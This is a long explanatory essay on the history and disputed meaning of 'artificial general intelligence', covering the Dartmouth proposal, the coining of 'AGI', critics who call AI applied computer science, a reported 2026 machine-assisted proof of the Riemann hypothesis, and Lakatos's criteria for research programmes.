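# Does "artificial general intelligence" still name a research programme? The term and the disputed definition of intelligence

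## The term "AGI" and the two senses of "artificial intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is broad rather than confined to one task, though people disagree about how broad and how capable it must be. The phrase came into regular use in the early 2000s, when a small group of researchers wanted a name for work on machines that could learn and reason across many domains, while most of their colleagues were building systems for single tasks. Companies later adopted the phrase as the name of a commercial goal, and some critics now doubt that it names anything. The dispute has roots in an older ambiguity, because "artificial intelligence" (AI) had two senses well before anyone added "general".

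### The Dartmouth conjecture

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reports general agreement that the mathematician John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work for two months the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The work would start from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and everything else that belongs to intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve, and they thought the group might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

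The conjecture is strong because it covers all of intelligence and implies that a good enough description is sufficient for a machine to simulate it, whatever the machine is made of. It leaves open whether a machine that simulates intelligence is itself intelligent.

The proposers' seven topics were a mixed bag. Several concern intelligence itself, such as how a network of artificial neurons could form concepts, or whether creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness added. Others would sit comfortably in any computer science department today. Under one heading McCarthy and colleagues wanted a measure of how efficient a calculation is, which they thought would require a theory of the complexity of functions. Not everyone at the workshop liked the name, either. Some lobbied for "complex information processing", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in 2024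 in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

### Classical, technical, strong and weak AI

The philosopher Vincent Müller calls the two kinds of work classical AI and technical AI. Classical AI is the research programme of creating computer-based agents that have intelligence. Technical AI is a collection of methods from computer science, including search, probabilistic reasoning, control engineering and machine learning, that engineers use to make systems perceive, model, plan and act. A route planner on a phone is technical AI because it searches a space of possible routes. Whether it brings anybody closer to creating an intelligent agent is a question for classical AI.

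Classical AI began with the theory that human thinking is computation, the rule-governed manipulation of symbols. If so, the same computation can run on other hardware, and a researcher can test a model of the mind by programming it and seeing what it does. On this view, AI and cognitive science are two approaches to the same project. Müller defines classical AI by its aim, which a neural network can serve as well as logical rules can. The word "classical" can mislead here, because many people use it for the symbolic methods that dominated the early decades.

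Because of the gap between the two senses, some people suggest dropping the word "intelligence" and speaking of machine learning or automation, which is close to arguing that current AI is applied computer science. Müller resists this suggestion. He thinks both traditions belong to a single, reasonably coherent programme of creating intelligent behaviour through computing machines. This definition covers both partly because it refers to intelligent *behaviour*, whereas classical AI aimed to create agents that *have* intelligence. Anyone who thinks a machine could behave intelligently without having intelligence will find the two traditions less unified than the definition suggests.

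John Searle, another philosopher, drew a different distinction that people often confuse with Müller's. He gave the name "strong AI" to a thesis he wanted to attack, that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things as people do. Weak AI is the more modest view that programs simulate mental states and are therefore useful for studying them.

Strong AI is a claim about minds, but AGI need not be. If a machine could do every task a person can do, it could still be unclear whether it understood anything. Conversely, if strong AI is true, a program with very limited abilities might still have a limited mind.

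### Two coinages

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online introduction to the field that the Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang still updates, dates the retreat from the Dartmouth aim to the 1970s and 1980s. Ambitious projects had failed, and mainstream researchers turned to particular domains and special-purpose solutions. The resulting systems, each built for one task or a small family of tasks, are usually called narrow AI. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing else of note.

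The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from that same year, in a paper concerned with arms races rather than with reforming AI research. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud 1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that self-replicating molecular machinery, or a weapons industry that ran without people, would make peace between equal powers unstable. He needed a term for the software that could run such an industry. He defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He cared about whether such systems could replace people, and added that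 they need not be modelled on the brain or be "conscious".

The phrase spread from a book title, not from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls thinking this title too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later cofounded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. Somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper only some years later.

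One alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly disparaging description of a machine like Deep Blue, and that Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning in philosophy. (Goertzel describes Searle's thesis as the idea that whatever acts as if it has a mind should count as having one, but Searle's own version concerns the program rather than behaviour.) "AGI" kept the link to "AI" and recalled the psychologists' "general intelligence", or *g*, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

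Goertzel acknowledged faults in the new name. "Intelligence" has no settled definition; Legg had helped to collect more than seventy. "General" is too strong, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Goertzel therefore treated generality as a matter of degree and distinguished it from how intelligent a system is. Much of the later confusion comes from overlooking that distinction.

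### A field with a name

Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and Wang dates it to 2006. In 2006 about forty researchers came to a workshop on AGI. The group started a conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because the mainstream of the field did not share its outlook. According to Wang, they did not agree on how to define AGI or how to build it, but they did agree that intelligence should be studied as a many-sided whole that applies to many situations. Many of them considered AGI to be the original AI, and added the "G" to distinguish it from problem-specific work that they thought had taken over the label. Müller similarly describes them as a minority who want to return to the ambitions of classical AI using the methods of technical AI.

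Colleagues outside the group could take the term as an insult. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the time and now a professor of ethics and technology, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". It divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on small problems, though work on some of those problems, including game playing, later helped advance the whole field.

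Even within the group, "general" had several meanings. Critics have taken it to mean able to solve every problem, an aim that Wang says no AGI researcher ever proposed. In the popular sense, it means able to solve whatever humans can solve. A mathematical reading requires the ability to solve every computable problem. That is roughly the standard of AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent, which is precise but which no computer can run. Wang's own project, a reasoning system called NARS, uses a looser definition, in which a general system can *try* any problem it is able to represent, with no guarantee of success. A machine might satisfy one of these definitions and fail the others, so two researchers could both work on AGI and have little to discuss.

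### From research label to company goal

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind that year with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, gave a talk on approaches to building AGI at a conference by San Francisco Bay. A magazine feature reposted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him hesitating before the word, as if suddenly aware of saying it aloud. That embarrassment had faded by 2018, when OpenAI's charter made AGI the whole company's goal and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

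That definition has more in common with Gubrud's than with anything from the 2006 workshop. It requires that the system can take over the work, and doesn't mention learning, reasoning or the unity of intelligence. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the finances of whoever offers them. They cite the charter, a reported measure of $100 billion in profit, and Mark Zuckerberg's admission in January 2024, while steering Meta towards AGI, that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. These examples are good evidence about companies, but weaker evidence about the researchers who organised the early conferences, who also lacked a shared definition but did not have such sums at stake.

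The idea of AGI gradually came to exclude physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Tasks like greasing a car remained hard for robots. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

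Large language models broadened the term in another way. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and act. In 2023 Microsoft researchers announced that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, showed "sparks" of AGI, and Wang complains that many people now treat "large language model" and "AGI" as synonyms. These models are hard to place in the old contrast between AGI and narrow AI, because their basic training has a single task, predicting the next word, yet users can ask them for almost anything.

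Developers support their claims for such systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. Some are borrowed human exams, like the bar exam. Others are purpose-built, like ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and infer its goal without instructions in words. Mitchell cautions that a machine with a high score on a human exam may not be able to do what a person with the same score could do.

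Discussion then shifted to superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in 2024 to cofound Safe Superintelligence, and an MIT Technology Review article quoted by Mind Matters in October 2025 called superintelligence "the hot new flavor". When the investor Masayoshi Son spoke at the White House in January 2025, he still expected AGI to come first and superintelligence to follow. By September 2026 many people were conflating the two. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who finds that people who say "AGI" often mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Musser explains that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Consciousness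 is not a measure of either breadth or level, which is why Gubrud could set it aside in 1997.

Popular usage has drifted further. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), an October announcement for a radio programme, gives finding a recipe, summarising a contract and explaining how a car works as examples of task-specific AI. It reserves "AGI" for systems that draft the contract on their own and drive the car, so it separates the two by autonomy. By the standards of "Real AI", one system that could do all three supposedly narrow tasks would be remarkably general.

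### Meaning, pursuit and achievement

Arguments about AGI tend to treat three separate questions as one: what the term means, whether anyone is pursuing AGI, and whether anyone has achieved it. The people at the 2006 workshop were plainly doing research of some kind, though they could not agree on a definition. The Dartmouth group pursued a goal they did not reach. AGI could also be achieved by people who did not set out to build it. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, and if so, it came from training whose immediate objective was to predict the next word.

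The meaning still has to come first, because the other two answers depend on it. Musser observes that machines reached AGI several years ago by some of the older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI offered a definition or a test when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Anyone who wants to check their claim has to choose one for them.

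## The argument that current AI is applied computer science

Some critics would decline to choose. In their view, the people who build today's systems are computer scientists solving practical problems, and the name "artificial intelligence" describes a hope more than an activity. Several authors defend parts of this view. Put together in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A field should take its name from what its workers do and can explain.
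2. Most people now working in AI build and tune computational methods for given tasks.
3. Success at those tasks neither requires a theory of intelligence nor produces one.
4. So "applied computer science", or "machine learning", is a better name than "artificial intelligence".

The argument is about what to call the field, so it could succeed even if some machine were intelligent. For thousands of years, brewers fermented beer without knowing what fermentation was, so nobody would call them microbiologists.

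Some critics go further and hold that no computer thinks. The programmer Mark Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, argues that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. He regards an algorithm as human thought stored in a form that a machine can execute. A patient person could in principle carry out the same steps, so the computer adds speed and saves labour. If Halpern is right, renaming the field is an easy decision. But critics can support a new name without taking a position on whether machines think.

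### Lighthill, Nilsson, Bundy and Jordan

An early version of the argument came from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and asked him for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on reading and correspondence. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), usually known as the 1973 Lighthill Report, divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people for specific purposes such as reading handwriting, translating or proving theorems. Category C was the computer modelling of the nervous system, which researchers could compare with data from biology and psychology. Category B, which Lighthill called building robots, was a "bridge" between the two and covered devices and programs that mimic human abilities without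 replacing anyone at useful work.

Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling both had clear aims, but that automation had more in common with computer science and control engineering, and brain modelling with neurobiology and psychology, than either had with the other. AI was a single field only if the research meant to connect them succeeded, and he concluded that it did not. General-purpose programs kept running into the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of combinations that a program must consider as its store of knowledge grows. Programs succeeded when their programmers had given them extensive human knowledge of one domain. He predicted that over the next 25 years each line of research would move closer to its own applications, until the field underwent "fission".

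Müller cites Lighthill's report for the suggestion that people should say "automation" instead of "AI". But Lighthill used "advanced automation" for only one of his categories and regarded another as part of the life sciences. His report gives more support to the claim that AI is not a unified field than to the claim that all of it is applied computer science.

Ten years later the AI researcher Nils Nilsson (1982), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the field with applied mathematics. He argued that AI researchers mainly devise languages for representing knowledge and techniques for manipulating those representations, which specialists in other subjects can then use. In his account, the researchers care more about the general form of a representation than about what it describes. But Nilsson allowed exceptions, which give AI some subject matter of its own in addition to its methods. No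 other specialty claims commonsense knowledge of the everyday world or knowledge about knowledge itself, so AI researchers have to study the content of both as well as the form.

Replying to a fellow AI researcher, Roger Schank, Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh observed in *The Nature of AI* (1983) that very few people in the field did the development work needed for a commercial product, and very few ran the experiments needed to show that a program worked as a human mind does. Most tried to write a program for something no program had done before, and developed new techniques along the way. In *What kind of field is AI?* (1990), Bundy named this activity "basic AI", to distinguish it from applied AI, which produces commercial, military or industrial products, and from cognitive science, which produces models of minds. Unlike a theory in cognitive science, a technique in basic AI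 can no more be true or false than internal combustion can, but one can ask how widely it applies and how efficient it is.

Bundy's basic AI is close to what the critics mean by computer science, but it is not *applied* computer science, because he uses "applied" only for people making products. He also admits that no sharp line separates AI algorithms from conventional ones, and says the difference has "something to do with" the algorithms' potential for simulating intelligent behaviour. Without the word "intelligent", he would therefore have no way to say which techniques belong to the field.

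Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made two complaints that are easy to confuse, one about engineering and the other about ability. *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019), responded to his article on why the AI revolution had not happened yet. It singled out his call for a proper engineering discipline for systems that learn from data, so that they "work as claimed". Grosz agreed that many people had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering. In *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021), Jordan said that systems were competent at low-level pattern recognition but merely imitated human intelligence at the cognitive level. Five years of progress have badly weakened the complaint about ability, at least as a description of what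 machines can do. The call for an engineering discipline doesn't depend on machines being weak, and is arguably more pressing now that they are not.

Researchers working in the field also held this view, not only outsiders and elder statesmen. Agüera y Arcas recalls in *What Is Intelligence?* (published online by Antikythera) that most machine-learning researchers in the 2010s did not believe they were working on AI. They considered the term marketing-speak, at a time when an electric toothbrush was sold as artificially intelligent, and used it "only wincingly, with air quotes".

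### Naming a field for its aim

The critics' rule that a field should be named for what its researchers do and can explain is stricter than ordinary scientific practice. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes backward-looking definitions, which describe what researchers have tried or managed to do, from forward-looking ones, which describe what they ought or want to work on. The Dartmouth conjecture is a forward-looking definition, and the critics' rule allows only backward-looking ones. Rapaport gives the example of physicists, who kept the word "atom" after splitting what people had first conceived as indivisible.

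Lighthill himself supplied a good case for naming research by its aim. Some researchers who modelled the nervous system described their long-term goal as understanding the human intellect. He accepted this in the sense that cosmologists aim to understand the past, present and future of the universe. No single group does anything so general, but the work of many groups tends in that direction. Nilsson also relied on an aim when he classified AI as engineering. In the chapter after Bundy's, the philosopher Eric Dietrich cites Nilsson's 1971 view that AI either was already engineering or soon would be, because its main purpose was to make things.

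The critics can fall back on a weaker rule, that a name should not mislead people about what those in the field are doing. Under this rule, an aim justifies a name only while a reasonable number of people in the field pursue it, and the air quotes of the 2010s count against the name. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller 2007) describes a similar retreat that began in the 1980s, towards a highly successful technical discipline with no pretence to build complete intelligent agents or explain natural intelligence. Müller thought the retreat too modest but did not deny that it had happened.

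What workers do is also harder to observe than the rule implies. *The two kinds of artificial intelligence*, an essay on the confusion between studying people and engineering machines, cites Philip Agre's remark that AI researchers were engineers covertly doing philosophy. Agre, an AI researcher turned critic of the field, wanted them to do it openly. The essay itself criticises journalists, investors and philosophers who comment on AI without taking enough time to understand what the engineers build. If both complaints are fair, calling AI "applied computer science" would correct the commentators' mistake but help the engineers go on hiding their philosophy.

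### One model, many tasks

For most of the field's history, AI work did consist of building methods for given tasks. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron, an early pattern recogniser, to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Their makers trained each one for a particular purpose. Mathematically, an image classifier of the 2010s approximated a function from pictures to labels such as "shoe" or "chihuahua". Few people saw how general intelligence could be a function of that sort.

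Language models do not fit this description well because their single task, predicting text, is an unusual one that researchers had long called "AI-complete". According to Alex_Altair and Costanza R in *AI-Complete*, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in complexity theory. An efficient solution to any one NP-complete problem would give an efficient solution to every problem in a large class. Similarly, a problem is AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI, so some people prefer the term "AGI-complete".

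Agüera y Arcas uses the older term and explains it with unfinished sentences. Completing one about the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies takes two facts and some arithmetic. Another is about what Jen's friends decided to do when she hadn't gone outside for days after her dog died, and completing it requires imagining what they thought she was feeling. Any test that people can express in language can take this form, so next-word prediction includes every task a person can do at a keyboard, but not physical tasks such as walking the dog or folding laundry.

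The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Complexity theorists prove that a solution to one NP-complete problem can be converted into solutions to the others, whereas the case for language rests on well-chosen examples. Many predictions are also trivial, such as the word after "Humpty", and a model can speed up typing on a phone while getting all the difficult ones wrong. The examples do establish that *perfect* text prediction would require very broad abilities, but they leave open how broad the abilities of a good but imperfect predictor must be.

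Agüera y Arcas's team had built the word predictor for Google's phone keyboard, and he, like most researchers, expected real intelligence to need something extra in the code. In 2021 he spent many late nights chatting with LaMDA, a much larger Google model that also predicted the next word. He told MIT's Poggio Lab that LaMDA could write a short working function that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a concept he had just invented and defined for it. Nobody had built LaMDA specifically for any of these tasks.

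The critics can reply that the developers of such a model still choose a training objective, adjust the method and score the result on benchmarks, and that all of this is computer science. They are right, but they can no longer say the work is "for given tasks". "Applied" also looks like the wrong adjective, because one of Bundy's criteria for a good technique in basic AI is its power, which includes the range of problems it works on, and by that standard the language model is an outstanding piece of basic work. "Machine learning" is a better name because it correctly identifies the method, but it doesn't distinguish a spam filter from a system that can discuss Jen's grief.

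Part of Lighthill's evidence is also out of date. He observed that programs succeeded in proportion to the detailed knowledge they used, and he expected specialisation to follow. Language models confirm the observation, since they absorb enormous amounts of knowledge from text, but specialisation did not follow because a single system could learn about thousands of domains without a programmer entering the knowledge. Lighthill also reported that people who had studied the work generally expected no such broad learning system to appear in the twentieth century, and none did.

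### Success without a theory

Nobody needed a theory of intelligence to build LaMDA. Agüera y Arcas had expected general intelligence to depend on some special structure, but he judged that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, has none. It happens to suit parallel training on very large collections of text. His interviewer at the Poggio Lab cited a comparison by the lab's head, Tomaso Poggio, that AI is now where electricity was between Volta, who invented the battery, and Maxwell, who supplied the equations. Agüera y Arcas agreed that engineering was ahead of theory.

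The comparison supports the critics' claim that success requires no theory, but it weakens their rule that workers must be able to explain what they name. Between Volta and Maxwell nobody could fully explain electricity, yet plenty of people were studying it and were right to say so. The rule is also awkward for the name "computer science" if the computer scientists in question can't say in any detail how their trained networks reach an answer.

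It is harder to settle whether success produces a theory. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that language models powerfully vindicate the predictive brain hypothesis, the idea that brains evolved to predict the future. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika similarly hold that advances in AI are making people reconsider what intelligence is. "Vindicate" seems too strong, because a text predictor that behaves intelligently would show only that prediction is one way to get intelligent behaviour, not that brains use it.

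But a working system can refute a theory even when it can't confirm one. Suppose a psychologist holds that nobody can explain a joke without purpose-built machinery for reasoning about other minds. A network that explains jokes without being designed with such machinery is at least a serious problem for that theory, though the psychologist may answer that the machinery developed during training. Lighthill, a critic of the field, credited computer models with helping psychology separate theories that might be true from theories that "simply cannot be made to work".

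Rapaport argues against the opposition between computer science and the study of intelligence. He defines AI as the branch of computer science that tries to understand cognition computationally, and its main question as how much of cognition is computable. A process is computable if some algorithm produces the same outputs from the same inputs, whether or not people do it that way. AI researchers work on the assumption that all of cognition is computable. Showing that some part is not would require a proof like the one for the halting problem, which establishes that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Failed attempts would not be enough, since somebody might always think of a new method.

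If Rapaport is right, an engineer who gets a machine to perform a cognitive task has contributed to the study of cognition, whatever the engineer's motives. The contribution may be small, since it shows that the ability is computable but little about how it works. Rapaport also counts consciousness and emotion as cognitive states, and one may doubt that matching outputs to inputs would settle anything about those.

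Rapaport also adopts the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro's division of AI into advanced engineering, computational psychology and computational philosophy. The critics can accept this division and still point out that nearly everybody is working on the engineering. That work bears on the question Rapaport has identified, but it may not be the question most researchers are asking.

Wang, to whom Rapaport was replying, agrees with much of what the critics say. He argues that AI is not part of computer science, because conventional programs follow predetermined procedures, whereas an intelligent system has to adapt when it lacks knowledge and resources. The critics conclude that the field should give up the name, but Wang would keep it for a different group of researchers.

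Müller proposes that the creation of intelligent behaviour through computing machines unites the classical and technical traditions. This makes behaviour the goal, so a field can deserve its name without having a theory. Müller can therefore accept that success neither requires nor produces a theory, and deny that this matters. He still has to say which behaviour is intelligent, because otherwise a payroll program would count as AI.

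### The AI effect

Computer scientists have long complained that a problem stops counting as AI once somebody solves it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Rapaport quotes an early version from Bertram Raphael, who called AI "a collective name for problems" that we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Martha Pollack, a former AI researcher and later president of Cornell University, lamented to Wired that people come to see each solution as "just another computer system". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people downgrade a skill to something mechanical when a machine acquires it, to preserve what is special about humans. People stopped treating chess as a proxy for thought soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in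 2025 by convincing judges in conversation that it was the human, but the result barely made the news.

If Hofstadter is right, the AI effect undermines the argument. People who reclassify every solved AI problem as computing will always find that AI's successes are computing, whatever machines do. Bundy saw the same fault in a definition Schank had suggested, that AI means getting a machine to do what only humans have done before. Under that definition, nobody could succeed at AI, because solving a task would remove it from the field. Schank had already withdrawn the definition himself because it made the meaning of AI shift.

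Halpern, by contrast, takes the reclassification Pollack complains about to be a discovery that the machine never had any intelligence, only a technique that people had not yet understood. He expects the breakthrough in neural networks to turn out to be "just more software" too, once investigators work out what happens in the inner layers.

Neither reading fits every case, and the reason for reclassifying matters. Before Deep Blue, many people supposed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue did it by fast search and could do little else, so they had good reason to conclude that chess was a poor test. They were learning from evidence, which supports the critics. Daniel Schlegel made a point to Rapaport that also supports them, that an action may stop being intelligent once someone understands the problem so well that it no longer requires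 adaptation.

Halpern, by contrast, reclassifies a system because people can explain it. By that standard, humans would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained the brain. If they would still count, explaining how a network works can't by itself show that it lacks intelligence.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The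 Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

A proof checker applies fixed rules, so checking the proof is uncontroversially ordinary computing. The disagreement is over how to describe the search that found the proof.

Lighthill listed theorem proving under advanced automation, so he would presumably have called the proof an application. People had written the function that evaluated positions in the chess programs of his day, and he concluded that the intelligence was human and the computer provided speed and reliability. A critic could say the same of Claude, which learned from the writings of mathematicians and worked with one of them.

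This argument is harder to make about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis than about chess programs, because chess programmers knew how to evaluate a position, while no mathematician knew how to prove the hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

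This proof is a particular difficulty for Halpern's principle that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do, because somebody would have had to know how to order the proof. He could answer that Anthropic's engineers knew how to order the *training*. That is true, but it would be equally true of any trained machine, including one that matched people at everything, so the principle would no longer give a reason to deny that a machine is intelligent.

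The critics have a stronger argument if they judge the machine separately from the field. They can concede that the proof is evidence of intelligence in Claude and still classify the episode as applied computer science, because it produced a theorem about prime numbers and nobody needed a theory of intelligence to obtain it. This position is consistent, but critics who hold it can no longer suggest that the word "intelligence" is out of place in descriptions of what the field makes.

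In December 2025, before the Riemann proof, Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that a test made entirely of unsolved mathematical problems would be especially informative, because their solutions could not be in the training data. He said any score above zero would mean that a model had done something both correct and creative, and would make it much harder to argue that such models were not intelligent. He did not think a machine had to pass the test to count as intelligent, since most people would fail it. The Riemann proof is about as clear a pass as he could have asked for, apart from the question of how much Alpöge contributed.

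Rapaport's question about computability needs care here, because a computer could always have found the proof in principle, by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. That procedure works for any provable statement, but for an interesting theorem it would take far longer than the age of the universe. The news in November was therefore that finding the proof had become feasible. Optimists in the 1950s and 1960s had hoped to automate theorem proving with methods from logic, but they failed because of the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill expected any progress to come from detailed observation of how mathematicians prove theorems, and training a model on what mathematicians have written at least loosely resembles that.

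People who regard the proof as evidence of *general* intelligence have to point not only to its difficulty but also to Claude's ability to hold conversations and write software. If a program that could only prove theorems had found the same proof, it would have shown about as much general intelligence as Deep Blue did by playing chess, though mathematicians would have valued the proof equally.

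## Whether general-intelligence research is a live programme

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a result, and a field can produce many results without pursuing any theory of intelligence. So far "research programme" has meant little more than a group of people working towards an aim, as it does in Müller's description of classical AI. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos defined the phrase more strictly and proposed a way to judge whether a programme is making progress.

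### Lakatos's criteria

In the BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed that philosophers should judge whole series of theories instead of single hypotheses. The theories in a series share a "hard core" of assumptions that researchers refuse to give up. In Newtonian physics, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Researchers freely revise the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it, such as those about the masses of the planets or the bending of light in the atmosphere.

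Astronomers need both Newton's laws and the belt of auxiliary hypotheses to predict anything, since the laws alone don't determine where Mars will be tonight. If Mars then turns up in the wrong place, they know that the laws and the hypotheses can't all be true, but they can't tell from logic alone which to reject. Newtonians kept the laws and revised the belt. They might suppose, for example, that an unseen planet was pulling Mars off course, and calculate where to look for it with a telescope.

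Such loyalty could protect any theory forever, so Lakatos needed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he required a progressive programme to be both theoretically progressive, meaning that each new version predicts facts that earlier versions did not, and empirically progressive, meaning that some of those predictions come true. The predictions also have to be surprising by the standards of rival programmes and common opinion. Edmond Halley met this standard when he used Newton's theory to calculate the return of a comet, which came back as predicted after both men had died.

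A degenerating programme yields no new predictions, or only false ones, and its supporters explain each failure afterwards. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained why their prediction had failed.

He was lenient in other respects. There are always facts that a theory can't explain, so he didn't think they discredited it. He accepted that a young programme may need decades before its predictions succeed, and that researchers may honestly stay with a degenerating one in the hope of reviving it, as long as they keep its record public.

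These criteria apply differently to AI than to physics. Bundy pointed out that a technique can't be true or false, and neither can a goal. To have a research programme in Lakatos's sense, AGI researchers therefore need a hard core that could be true or false, such as the claim that a certain mechanism is enough to produce general intelligence.

### A community, a goal and a programme

"AGI" can refer to a community, a goal or a research programme, and evidence that one of these exists is often weak evidence that the others do.

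AGI researchers still hold an annual conference and publish a peer-reviewed journal that is free to read. When Wang updated his introduction to the field in February 2026, he listed thirteen representative projects that were clearly aimed at AGI, still very active and well documented. One of them, ChatGPT, represents all large language models. He left out AlphaGo and IBM's Watson because they were not aimed at AGI, and Brooks's robot Cog because it was no longer active. In the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections, including three that critics still make: that general intelligence does not exist, that AGI research is unfruitful and that AGI is nothing but hype.

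As a goal, AGI has richer backers. OpenAI's charter includes it, and Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, often talks about when it will arrive, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). Others now use a grander term. Zuckerberg wants Meta to give billions of people a personal "superintelligence", as IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026) reported. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objected that such names distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect public concern.

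Academic researchers are less enthusiastic about pursuing AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research. Of these, 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. About 70% nevertheless opposed halting AGI research until people have full control of such systems. Scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to 76%. Fortune (2025) noted that not all academics were sceptical, since prominent figures like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning about the dangers of powerful AI.

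Lakatos would have given these percentages little weight. He held that a theory can be scientifically valuable even if nobody believes it, because its value depends on how well the facts support it. Whether anyone has a research programme in his sense depends on what particular groups of researchers assumed, what they predicted and what happened.

### Cognitive architectures

Many people in the community around the AGI Society build cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of mechanisms for memory, reasoning, learning and action that a system uses for every task. Wang says a typical AGI project consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a formal model of the theory and a computer program. This resembles Lakatos's scheme, because the builders can revise the program or the model while keeping the theory.

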